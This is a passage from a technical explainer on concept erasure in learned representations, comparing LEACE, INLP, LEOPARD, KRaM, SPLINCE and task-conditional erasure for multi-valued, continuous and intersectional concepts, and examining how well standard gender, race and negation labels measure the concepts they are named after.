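Using several types of edit reduces the risk of missing part of the concept. In the example with pronouns and names, a second set of pairs that swaps only the names has a mean difference of (0, 2), and deleting both directions removes gender completely. Joshi and He found a similar benefit for classifiers. With the size of the training set fixed, more types of edit led to higher accuracy on a different collection of sentences.

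## What changes when a concept has more than two values or varies by degree?

A concept with several values can occupy several directions, so an eraser may have to delete a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single line. When a concept varies by degree, as age does, the erased subspace also depends on how people turn degrees into labels.

### Why k values remove at most k − 1 directions

For a label with k values, LEACE uses k columns of zeros and ones, one column for each value. Every example has a single 1, in the column of its own value. The proof in *LEACE* uses the fact that column j of the cross-covariance is then

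P(Z = j)(μⱼ − μ)

where μⱼ is the mean of group j and μ is the overall mean. Because μ is the weighted average of the group means, the k columns add up to zero. Each column is therefore minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most k − 1 directions. LEACE deletes the space they span and no more. The number can be lower than k − 1. If the means of three groups lie on one line, for example, deleting that line is enough.

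INLP has no such limit. When *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, its method removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. Mean projection also needs one fewer projection than there are groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested it on feminine, masculine and neutral words, where two projections lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to about 34%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

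Erasing a label with many values can remove a lot of information. With 769 values, LEACE could delete everything in a vector of 768 numbers.

### Three groups in a plane

Suppose groups A, B and C are the same size and have the means shown below. The table gives their means after mean projection with three different sets of labels.

| Group | Original mean | Fitted on A and B only | A and B merged, against C | Fitted on all three |
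|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

An eraser fitted on A and B deletes only the first coordinate, so C remains distinguishable by its second. Fitting on all three groups gives two independent differences, (2, 0) and (1, 1), and deleting both removes the whole plane. If the vectors had more coordinates, the eraser would leave those outside the plane unchanged.

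If the labels merge A and B into one group, erasure deletes only the second coordinate and leaves A and B as far apart as before. The mean of a merged group also depends on the proportions of the original groups in it. If B and C are merged and equally common, their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the direction from A to that mean is about 18 degrees from the first axis. If B is nine times as common as C, the angle is only 3 degrees. Two datasets with the same "other" category can therefore give different erased directions, even if the model represents every group identically in both.

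One-against-the-rest labels are a form of merging. The difference between group j and everyone else is

(μⱼ − μ) / (1 − P(Z = j))

which points along the same line as column j of the cross-covariance. Using only the label "A or not" removes one direction and may leave B and C distinguishable. Using all k of these labels together gives LEACE exactly the same subspace as the original label.

Adding neutral words to a set of masculine and feminine words changes what the eraser removes only if the neutral mean lies off the line through the masculine and feminine means. This might happen because the gendered words include more first names. The eraser then also deletes the direction that separates gendered words from neutral ones, which hides whether a word is gendered at all. That is more than someone needs if they only want to hide which gender a word has.

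### Rare groups

Each extra value requires estimating another mean, and some values may have few examples. LEACE removes the direction for a rare value as completely as the direction for a common one, even if the mean is poorly estimated.

A rare group's true mean might be 4 away from the overall mean, in vectors of 768 numbers that each have variance 1 within a group. With 30 examples, the error in the estimated mean has a length of about 5, more than the true distance. Deleting the estimated direction leaves about 78% of the true distance and also removes a largely random direction from the other groups' vectors. With 3,000 examples, deleting the estimated direction leaves about 13%.

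This problem would not show up in the data used to fit LEACE. If a group has only one member in that data, LEACE moves that member exactly to the overall mean, but a new member of the same group could land far from the mean.

Merging rare groups gives a steadier estimate, but it leaves the merged groups distinguishable from one another. Haghighatkhah and colleagues expect sparse data to be a problem for removing stereotypes about non-binary people, since texts contain few references to them. (Whether binary gender labels fit the intended concept is a separate matter.)

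### Race and religion in word vectors

*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) was an early extension of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for gender to more than two groups. It replaced pairs such as *she* and *he* with sets containing a word for each racial or religious group, and kept the top few principal components instead of only the first.

The person applying this method, not the label, determines how many directions it deletes. Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing the number by inspecting how much variance each direction explains, or by setting a threshold. In the example with A, B and C, the first coordinate explains 75% of the variance between the means, but deleting only that direction would leave C distinguishable. Dev and colleagues deleted two directions for religion and one for nationality, although the differences between their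 eight words for each concept can span seven.

Manzini and colleagues measured the result by the average cosine distance between words for the groups and words for stereotyped attributes, where 1 means no association on average. The distance rose from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. But words with similar biases were still neighbours after the edit. Deleting more directions weakened this clustering, which suggests that the top few had not captured the whole concept.

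### Gender with three values

Linear guardedness only requires the groups to have equal means, but nonlinear erasure requires their whole distributions to match. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which learns a projection that minimises the differences between the groups' projected distributions, summed over every pair of groups. A concept with three values has three pairs, and one with ten values has 45. The user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps.

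LEOPARD was tested on GloVe vectors for 21,996 words labelled male-biased, female-biased or neutral. The labels come from each word's position along a gender direction, so the third value means neutral rather than a third gender. The best version of LEOPARD first removes two dimensions with a variant of LEACE, then learns a further projection.

| Method | Nonlinear probe, three values | Neighbours kept (0.5 is random, 1 is perfect) | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
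|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 36.4% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 36.1% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 75 dimensions | 39.7% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| LEACE variant, then LEOPARD, keeping 125 dimensions | 36.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

FaRM and KRaM are erasers that edit the vectors with a neural network. Every method except LEOPARD used alone brought the probe's accuracy to within about three percentage points of chance. The two-stage version preserved the most of the original space, but it still removed 175 of the 300 dimensions. Linear guardedness for the same three values requires removing only two, so nearly all of the other 173 were removed to hide gender from nonlinear probes.

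In his later work on MUtE, Saillenfest also erased religion, which had five values, from embeddings of online comments. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell to about that of always guessing the most common group. MUtE predicts which group an input belongs to and applies a transformation fitted to that group, so a comment assigned to the wrong religion gets the wrong transformation.

### Concepts that vary by degree

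A single column of group numbers lets LEACE remove only one direction, and which direction depends on the numbering. If A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, LEACE deletes the direction (1, 1). If they are numbered in the order A, C, B, it deletes (1, 0). In both cases, the three group means are still not all equal.

When the numbers have a real meaning, as with age or income, a single column makes more sense. LEACE accepts such labels, but its guarantee is weaker. The theorem that zero cross-covariance protects against linear predictors under every convex loss was proved for categorical labels, and *LEACE* extends it to continuous labels only for least-squares regression. Zero covariance then means the best linear prediction of Z from X is a constant, but the average of X can still vary with Z along a curve.

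Let Z be uniform on [−1, 1] and let X = Z². The covariance is

E[Z³] − E[Z²]E[Z] = 0

so LEACE changes nothing, although X reveals exactly how far Z is from zero. A linear predictor can even use X under another convex loss. Suppose someone wants to predict a value that Z will stay below 90% of the time. The best constant is 0.8, but a prediction that rises slightly with X has a lower expected loss, because Z is more likely to be near 1 when X is large.

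A common alternative is to cut the range of Z into bins and treat each bin as a category.

| Bins | Mean of X in each bin | What LEACE removes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0, 0 to 1 | 0.33, 0.33 | Nothing |
| −1 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 | 0.25, 0.58 | X |
| Three equal bins | 0.48, 0.04, 0.48 | X |

With two equal bins, X has the same mean in both, so the eraser leaves X intact. Moving the cut or adding a third bin makes the eraser delete X completely. The number of bins and the placement of the cuts therefore help define what the eraser removes.

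In a larger space, b bins can remove up to b − 1 directions, so finer bins capture more complicated curves but leave fewer examples for each mean. Someone who knows the likely shape of the curve can avoid bins by giving LEACE a second label column containing Z². In this example, the covariance between Z² and X is about 0.09, so LEACE would delete X.

### KRaM and binned erasers

Many nonlinear erasers also need categories. LEOPARD and MUtE compare separate groups, and the method of Simai and colleagues assumes a discrete set of concept values. KRaM, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023), is instead designed to use numbers or lists of numbers directly as labels.

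KRaM scores how similar each pair of labels is, then trains a network to push apart the vectors of examples with similar labels, so that closeness no longer indicates a similar label. A penalty keeps the volume of the space roughly constant, because spreading the vectors out without limit could leave the groups separable by a curved boundary, and squeezing them together would destroy other information.

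Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared KRaM with INLP, FaRM and RLACE, three erasers that they fitted to binned labels. RLACE trains a projection against a linear classifier. They tuned the number of bins. One dataset was synthetic, with concept values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The other described 1,994 US communities. Its concept was the share of African American residents, and the task was to predict the rate of violent crime. The table gives the mean squared error of nonlinear probes after erasure.

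| Method | Synthetic: error on concept | Communities: error on concept | Communities: error on crime | Communities: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| INLP, binned | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| RLACE, binned | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.81 |
| FaRM, binned | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.62 |
| KRaM | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.59 |
| Random vectors | 0.174 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.50 |

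KRaM has the highest error on the concept in both datasets, apart from random vectors. But on the synthetic data, always guessing the average gives an error of 0.083, which binned INLP already reaches. Any error above that shows that the probe fitted noise, not that the eraser removed more. INLP also kept more of the neighbours on this data, scoring 0.85 against KRaM's 0.67. On the communities data, KRaM's higher error on the concept came with a larger loss on the task, as the error in predicting crime rose by half.

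In the synthetic data, a probe can also miss information about the concept that remains after erasure. The concept value sets both the mean and the variance of the 100 coordinates. After an eraser deletes the direction in which the mean moves, the length of the remaining vector still predicts the value with a mean squared error of only about 0.007.

KRaM can also treat religion as a list of scores. In a collection of online comments, each comment had separate scores for Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other religions. A comment about both Jews and Muslims can score highly on both, whereas a single category would allow only one. Since the six scores need not add up to a constant, their cross-covariance with the representations can span six directions, instead of the five possible with a single six-way category.

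Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used KRaM to erase these scores from GPT-3.5 embeddings. For most of the religions, KRaM raised the probe's error more than the binned baselines did, by up to 76% over the best baseline. Accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

### Combinations of attributes

Some associations belong to a combination of attributes. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (Cheng, Kim and Liu, 2022) gives the example of "hair weaves", which people stereotypically associate with African American women, but not with African Americans or women in general.

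Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. One coordinate records gender and another records race. A third is +1 for Black women and white men, and −1 for Black men and white women, so its average is zero within each gender and each race. Erasing gender and race separately therefore linearly guards both labels but leaves the third coordinate unchanged. That coordinate still helps identify Black women, who make up half of the people at +1 and none of those at −1. Erasing a single label with four values, one for each combination, deletes all three coordinates.

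Nonlinear erasers can miss this too. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest extending LEOPARD to several concepts by adding up a separate loss for each. In this example, the third coordinate has the same distribution for women as for men, and for Black people as for white people, so neither loss would detect it.

Erasing m two-valued attributes removes at most m directions if each attribute has its own label, and at most 2ᵐ − 1 if each combination of values does. For four attributes, the limits are 4 and 15. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches with INLP on tweets labelled for hate speech and for the author's gender, age, location and race. They also tried all 80 overlapping groups, such as women, white women and white women in the US. Deleting a direction for each group removed 80 dimensions per round, and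 performance collapsed after four rounds, so they deleted only the main direction in each round. The means of these 80 groups span at most 15 directions, because every group is a union of the same 16 combinations.

The table shows the fairest models found with a performance drop of at most 10%. A gap is the difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate.

| INLP fitted on | F-score | Average gap | Largest gap |
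|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Separate attributes | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| Combinations | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| All overlapping groups | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |

*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* cites this work as showing that methods that treat attributes separately can be fair for each attribute but unfair for combinations of them.

The evidence is more mixed than the 2023 survey suggests. When Subramanian and colleagues allowed a drop of only 5%, fitting on each attribute separately gave the smallest average gap (0.079, against 0.083 and 0.086 for the other two versions), and fitting on all the overlapping groups raised the largest gap to 0.453, higher than without erasure. On biographies of nurses and surgeons, labelled by gender and by the wealth of the person's country, the three versions had almost the same average gap.

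One possible reason is that some groups are small. In those biographies, 87% of the nurses are women and 97.5% come from wealthy economies. If the two attributes were independent, about 3 nurses in 1,000 would be men from poorer economies.

Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid collecting data for each combination. Their method deletes the single direction closest to all three of the subspaces for gender, race and religion. For gender and race, they compared this direction with one built from names typical of the combined groups. It was more similar to the name-based direction than either separate subspace was, but most of the similarities were still close to zero, which they attribute partly to the small word lists. The method assumes that the separate subspaces contain the direction for the combination. In the example with four groups, that direction is at right angles to both the gender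 and race axes, so the method would leave it in place.

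## Do the labels record the concept that people mean to remove?

The labels in the standard test sets usually record a sign of the concept, such as a pronoun, a photograph or a way of spelling, but papers on erasure tend to name the label after the concept itself.

A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. An operationalization is a rule that turns observable facts into a value for the construct. Social scientists use the term *construct validity* for how well a measurement matches the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computer systems to reveal mismatches between constructs and their operationalizations.

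A concept label is an attempt to measure the intended concept. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the components of construct validity in Jacobs and Wallach's framework, three of which bear directly on erasure. A label has content validity if it captures every relevant aspect of the concept. If it doesn't, part of the concept can survive the edit. A label has discriminant validity if it doesn't pick up other concepts. If it does, an eraser would delete those as well. A label has convergent validity if it agrees with other measurements of the same concept. Validity is a matter of degree and depends on context, so a label can be good enough for one purpose but not another.

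### How people made five standard sets of labels

| Labels | Observed | Inferred | Usual name in erasure papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word lists | A word vector's position between *he* and *she* | Whether the word leans male, female or neither | Gender |
| Bias in Bios | Pronouns in a biography | The person's gender | Gender |
| DIAL, or Twitter-AAE | A tweet's words and location | The dialect, and from it the author's race | Race |
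| PAN16 | The name and photograph on a profile | The author's gender | Gender |
| MultiNLI | Words such as *no* and *never* | Nothing | Negation |

Only the first set of labels, the word lists, comes from the representation itself. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position along the *he*–*she* direction, so a linear probe was bound to separate the two gendered groups before erasure. The probe's perfect score is therefore no evidence that the labels capture gender.

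The same problem affects their comparison between learned and hand-picked directions. Deleting ten directions found by INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting the directions of ten word pairs such as *woman* and *man* lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender is encoded in many subtle ways that people would not think of. But both scores measure how well a classifier recovers the *he*–*she* labels, which isn't quite the same as gender.

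Their other measurements are mixed evidence for convergent validity. After INLP, male and female first names no longer differed significantly in their association with career and family words, or with science and arts words. But the correlation between a profession's original gender bias and the bias of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

**Biographies.** De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronouns as likely self-identified gender, but add that they can't be sure the subjects wrote the texts.

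Pronoun labels can be accurate for nearly everyone and still leave the intended concept unclear. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, which changed the predicted occupation in 4.6–12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. They point out that this doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, because everything else that correlates with gender, such as the person's career, would also have to change. Someone who fits an eraser to pronoun labels has to decide whether "gender" means only explicit markers such as pronouns and titles, or also everything that correlates with them.

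Different forms of a pronoun aren't interchangeable either. In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) examined a popular test of whether models link pronouns to the right person in a sentence. The test has 89 sentence templates for *he* and *she*, 27 for *his* and *her*, and 4 for *him* and *her*. They criticise it for treating these forms as equivalent and for using pronouns as a proxy for social gender. On their own balanced version, one language model was right 94.3% of the time for forms like *he*, but 81.9% for forms like *him*. In other models, the measured bias also differed between forms such as *him* and *his*.

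**Dialect and race.** Inferring the race labels for tweets takes more steps. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent in the United States in 2013. They matched each tweet to its census area, which typically has 600–3,000 residents, and averaged the racial make-up of these areas across each user's tweets. They call the result a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

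Next, they fitted a model in which each of four demographic groups has its own distribution of words and each tweet draws on a mix of these distributions. The census figures set the initial expectation for a tweet's mix, but the tweet's words can override it. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore be classified as unlike African-American English.

Blodgett and colleagues checked their model against 31 spellings that reflect known features of African-American pronunciation, such as *iont* for "I don't". The model linked 30 of them to its African-American word distribution. This is good evidence that the labels track a dialect, but not that they track race. Blodgett and colleagues state that not all African Americans speak African-American English and that not all of its speakers are African American.

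Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used these labels to test erasure. They treated the two dialect categories as proxies for Black and white authors, kept only labels with confidence above 80%, and warned that the way the labels were constructed ties them closely to language. A classifier trained on the tweets predicted "race" with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for gender in PAN16. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that Blodgett and colleagues had derived the race labels partly from the tweets' words.

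Later papers often leave these steps out. Kumar and colleagues describe the label simply as the author's race. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that the label corresponds to linguistic style, but still present their method as erasing race.

**Author gender.** In *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) describe how annotators looked for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a personal Twitter account. The annotators inferred each person's gender from the photograph and name, and dropped unclear cases. Two people worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. The English training data contain 428 authors with up to 1,000 tweets each, and each tweet is given its author's gender label.

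The annotators recorded the gender that strangers perceive. Dropping unclear cases makes the labels more consistent, but it prevents anyone from using this dataset to test how an eraser treats people whose gender isn't obvious from a name and photograph. If a profile gave no date of birth, the annotators estimated age from the year the person started a degree, which assumes that people start degrees at about the same age. Someone who began a degree in 2000 at age 40 would be labelled 25–34.

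**Negation.** Each example in MultiNLI pairs a sentence with a second one that a crowd worker wrote to follow from it, contradict it or do neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation. Partly because of such habits, a classifier given only the second sentence labelled about 53% of the pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

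Kumar and colleagues defined their concept as the presence of words like *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*. This label records exactly whether a text contains the listed words, without guessing anything about a person. Its content validity depends on the purpose. If the target is negation in general, the list needs *not*, which isn't among the four examples. That word produces the contradiction in Gururangan and colleagues' illustration, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

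If the target is the set of shortcuts that the workers left in the data, a list of negation words is too narrow. In MultiNLI, each of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in no more than 7.6% of the contradictions. In SNLI, a similar dataset, workers also wrote contradictions using *sleeping*, which contradicts almost any activity.

### Factual and stereotyped gender

Gender labels for words often combine two concepts. The word *woman* is feminine by definition, while *nurse* is feminine only by stereotype. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls these factual and stereotypical gender. People who want to remove gender bias usually mean stereotypical gender, and would not want a model to start calling a woman "he".

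To compare the two, Veloso and Schütze built a benchmark from five kinds of expression: pronouns, explicit gender words such as *woman* and *female*, first names, nouns with a factual gender, and words with a stereotyped gender. Each prompt contains one kind and should be completed with another, which gives 20 types. For example, "The sister is nice, isn't" should continue with *she* because of what *sister* means, whereas "The nurse is nice, isn't" leads to *she* only through a stereotype. They treat names as factual but acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be inaccurate. The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992.

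They first looked for *circuits*, which are small parts of a model that can perform a task mostly by themselves. They estimated how much each connection matters by replacing its signal with the signal from a prompt about the opposite gender. They then kept just enough of the most important connections for the circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

In the language models Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b, the circuits for factual and stereotyped gender overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for naming a gender from a stereotyped word recovered all of the model's performance at naming it from a pronoun. Part of the overlap may come from the shared form of the answer, since circuits worked somewhat better on prompts that asked for the same kind of word.

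Veloso and Schütze then tried to remove the stereotypes by *ablation*, which means fixing the output of chosen neurons at a constant value. They chose the 50 that contributed most when the model inferred gender from stereotyped words. The table shows the probability of the stereotyped or factually correct answer, relative to the opposite gender and a neutral option.

| Model and ablation | Stereotyped answer, before and after | Factual answer, before and after |
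|---|---|---|
| Llama, neurons set to zero | 67.7%, 47.0% | 91.5%, 79.9% |
| Llama, neurons set to their average | 67.7%, 61.5% | 91.5%, 88.2% |
| Olmo, neurons set to their average | 63.7%, 49.8% | 90.1%, 57.5% |
| Llama, only neurons specific to stereotypes, set to zero | 67.7%, 68.0% | 91.5%, 91.8% |

In Llama, factual answers lost a little over half as many percentage points as stereotyped ones, whichever constant the researchers used. In Olmo, they lost more than twice as many. Ablating neurons that mattered only for stereotypes had almost no effect, so the damage came from neurons that the two kinds of gender share. Ablating random neurons in Llama had no significant effect.

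The kind of error matters too. When Veloso and Schütze set Llama's neurons to zero, most of the probability lost by stereotyped answers went to the neutral option, as someone trying to reduce bias would want. But on the factual prompts, where Llama had always ranked the right answer first, it now ranked the opposite gender first in 5.5% of cases and the neutral option first in 4.9%.

A test that covers only stereotypes would miss this damage, which made the model worse at matching "sister" with "she". On StereoSet, a common stereotype benchmark, the share of cases in which Llama preferred the anti-stereotypical answer rose from 20.2% to 23.1%, though the underlying changes in probability were not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at StereoSet could take the result for a slight improvement.

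### Shared neurons and separate directions

These experiments test neuron ablation, not linear erasure. Two concepts can share every neuron and still lie along different directions, as in this example with two neurons:

| Word | Vector | First neuron set to zero | (1, 1) projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *woman* | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| *man* | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| *nurse* | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
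| *pilot* | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

Both neurons respond to both factual and stereotypical gender. Setting the first neuron to zero puts *woman* at the same point as *pilot* and *man* at the same point as *nurse*. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) removes the stereotype and leaves the factual difference unchanged.

A linear eraser's labels determine which of these edits it makes. If the label "feminine" covers *woman* and *nurse*, and "masculine" covers *man* and *pilot*, the group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Mean projection then deletes the first coordinate, which is the same as ablating the first neuron. If the labels cover only *nurse* and *pilot*, it deletes the direction (1, 1). Ravfogel and colleagues' word labels are the first kind, because sorting words by their position between *he* and *she* doesn't separate words gendered by definition from those gendered by association.

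In real models, the two directions may not be at right angles. If they meet at 60 degrees, for example, deleting the stereotype direction leaves 87% of the factual difference. Someone who wants to keep the whole factual difference can delete only the part of the stereotype direction that is at right angles to the factual one, but this leaves half of the stereotype. If the two directions coincide, no projection can separate them. Veloso and Schütze's results don't show what the angle is.

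### Attempts to remove one and keep the other

When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the gender direction out of word vectors, they exempted words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*. This protects the factual gender of the exempted words even if the two directions coincide, because their vectors don't change. The method requires a reliable list of such words and suits models with one vector per word. A single vector for a whole biography can reflect both *she* and *nurse*, so there is no separate vector to exempt.

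Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) used probes to separate factual from stereotyped gender signals in language models, so that they could remove the stereotyped ones and keep the factual ones. This approach needs separate labels for each, which the standard test sets don't provide. In Bias in Bios, for instance, the only gender label is the pronoun, which correlates with both the words that state a person's gender and the stereotypes about their work.

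### When a proxy is good enough

One view is that a proxy label is enough if it covers every way the concept does harm, even if it doesn't match the concept's full meaning. Erasure with a pronoun label can also remove much more than information about the pronouns themselves, because an eraser removes whatever is linearly related to the label.

The biographies provide some evidence for this. Classifiers tend to recognise women less often than men in occupations with few women, and De-Arteaga and colleagues measured this tendency as a correlation. The correlation was still 0.71 with averaged word vectors after they deleted names and pronouns from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues left those words in and applied INLP, fitted to the gender labels, to the vectors, which reduced the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425.

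The opposing view is that a proxy misleads people if the harm comes from something the proxy leaves out. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, the words that best revealed gender were *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*, and their occupation classifier gave these words more weight than before. Someone who checked only for pronouns would have thought the text no longer revealed gender.

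An eraser fitted to a proxy label can fail in a similar way. Suppose there are 500 Black authors and 500 white authors. Of the Black authors, 300 write in African-American English, and the other 700 authors in the group write in Standard American English. One coordinate of the representation records dialect. Another is +1 for names typical of Black people and −1 for names typical of white people, and every author's name matches their race.

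LEACE, fitted to the dialect label, gives everyone the same dialect coordinate and moves the name coordinate of the 300 dialect speakers to 0. But the 200 other Black authors end up at 1.43 and the white authors at −0.57. These two groups are still 2 apart, so an employer could still tell them apart by their names. Researchers who called the dialect label "race" would report that they had linearly erased race.

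The two views are compatible because, on both, a proxy's value depends on how the harm occurs. Elazar and Goldberg defend binary gender labels on these grounds. They acknowledge that gender isn't binary, but argue that the labels are a useful approximation because binary categories still influence many real decisions. If the worry is an employer who reacts to the gender suggested by a name or photograph, PAN16's labelling method may even be better than asking people how they identify. But it doesn't help with harm to people whom the annotators excluded because their gender was unclear.

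The dialect labels may likewise suit one purpose, preventing errors on African-American English, better than their usual name suggests. Blodgett and colleagues found that standard language tools worked worse on text resembling this dialect, and they warn that sentiment-detection software may misread its speakers' opinions. Dialect is a better target than race for preventing such errors, because they depend on whether someone writes in the dialect, not on the writer's race.

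## What should be removed when the concept is associated with the task?

Even when a label records the intended concept perfectly, it doesn't settle how much correlated information to delete. If most nurses are women, knowing that someone is a nurse helps predict their gender. People who want to remove gender can reasonably disagree about whether to remove this information about occupation too, and four erasers treat it in four different ways.

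### Four definitions of the concept

LEACE counts everything that linearly predicts the concept label Z as part of the concept. It requires

Cov(r(X), Z) = 0

and never uses the task label W.

SPLINCE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds the requirement that the covariance with the task stay exactly as it was:

Cov(r(X), Z) = 0 and Cov(r(X), W) = Cov(X, W)

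Like LEACE, it takes the smallest change that meets its conditions. Both methods first whiten the data with the matrix S, then move each point along the concept's direction, S·Cov(X, Z), until no covariance with Z remains. LEACE stops at the nearest such point. SPLINCE stops in a different subspace, one that contains the task's direction, S·Cov(X, W). Undoing the whitening gives

r(x) = μ + S⁻¹ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ S (x − μ)

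The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the directions orthogonal to the concept's direction. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the task's direction and every direction orthogonal to both the task's and the concept's. If the two directions coincide, no edit can remove one and keep the other. If they are orthogonal after whitening, SPLINCE is the same as LEACE.

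In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) treat the concept and the task as two subspaces at right angles. Their method fits logistic regressions for Z and W together and keeps their weight vectors at right angles. An inner loop deletes task directions one by one until it finds no more, so the concept direction fitted to the remainder can't include any of them. An outer loop then deletes that concept direction from the original vectors and starts again.

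A direction counts as part of the concept only if it passes two statistical tests. It must predict Z better than always guessing the most common label would, and better than it predicts W. INLP applies only the first test.

The narrowest definition comes from He and colleagues, whose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, removes only what predicts Z among examples with the same task label:

Cov(r(X), Z | W = 0) = Cov(r(X), Z | W = 1) = 0

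To achieve this, it runs LEACE on two new label columns instead of Z. In the 1,000 biographies, where 80% of the nurses are women, the first column is 0.2 for female nurses, −0.8 for male nurses and 0 for all surgeons. The second column does the same for surgeons. The covariances of X with these columns are proportional to c₁ and c₀, the parts of the cross-covariance that arise within each profession. LEACE removes those parts and doesn't have to remove the part that comes from the association between gender and profession. The resulting single formula removes at most two directions and can be applied to a new vector without either label.

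### The same biographies under each definition

The table gives the output of all four erasers for the biographies with a gender coordinate g and a profession coordinate p, assuming that the regressions in joint subspace estimation find these two axes.

| Biography | Number | LEACE | SPLINCE | Joint subspace estimation | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 400 | (0, 0.4) | (0.38, 0.63) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
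| Male nurse | 100 | (0, 1.6) | (1.5, 2.5) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
| Female surgeon | 100 | (0, −1.6) | (−1.5, −2.5) | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −1) |
| Male surgeon | 400 | (0, −0.4) | (−0.38, −0.63) | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −1) |

Like LEACE, SPLINCE gives women and men the same overall mean but lets anyone who knows a person's profession infer their gender from the representation. It restores the original distance between the professions' means by pushing male nurses and female surgeons outwards, which widens the gap between women and men in the same profession from 1.2 to about 2.2.

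Joint subspace estimation and TC-LEACE instead map women and men who share a profession to the same point. Gender is then predictable only through profession, with 80% accuracy. TC-LEACE keeps only the part of the gender coordinate that profession already predicts. Both methods also leave p unchanged, so a frozen classifier that uses only p gives the same scores as before, which is not the case after LEACE or SPLINCE.

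### Why no edit can satisfy both conditions

He and colleagues prove that any edit that gives women and men equal means both overall and within each profession also destroys the linear information about profession.

Suppose women and men in the same profession have the same mean representation after the edit. Any linear score then has one average for nurses, u₁, and one for surgeons, u₀, regardless of gender. Let t₁ be the share of nurses among women and t₀ the share among men. The women's average score minus the men's is

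[t₁u₁ + (1 − t₁)u₀] − [t₀u₁ + (1 − t₀)u₀] = (t₁ − t₀)(u₁ − u₀)

Guardedness over the whole population requires this to be zero. If gender and profession are associated, t₁ and t₀ differ, so u₁ must equal u₀. The same argument applies to every linear score, so nurses and surgeons must have the same mean representation.

This result also applies to SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with W. Doing so keeps the professions' means apart, so SPLINCE must leave a difference between women and men within at least one profession. That difference has to cancel the gender gap that the professions would otherwise produce, so it must be larger when an eraser preserves more of the task signal. This is why SPLINCE has a larger gap than LEACE in the table.

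The same equation limits nonlinear erasers that try to make the whole vector statistically independent of gender. Here it applies to the probability that a score falls in a given range, rather than to the average score. If this probability depended only on profession, it would differ between women and men by t₁ − t₀ times its difference between the professions. Independence requires the difference between women and men to be zero for every range, so the score could contain no information about profession. Therefore, if an edit makes the vectors independent of gender but keeps some information about profession, someone who knows both the vector and the profession can learn more about gender than someone who knows only the profession.

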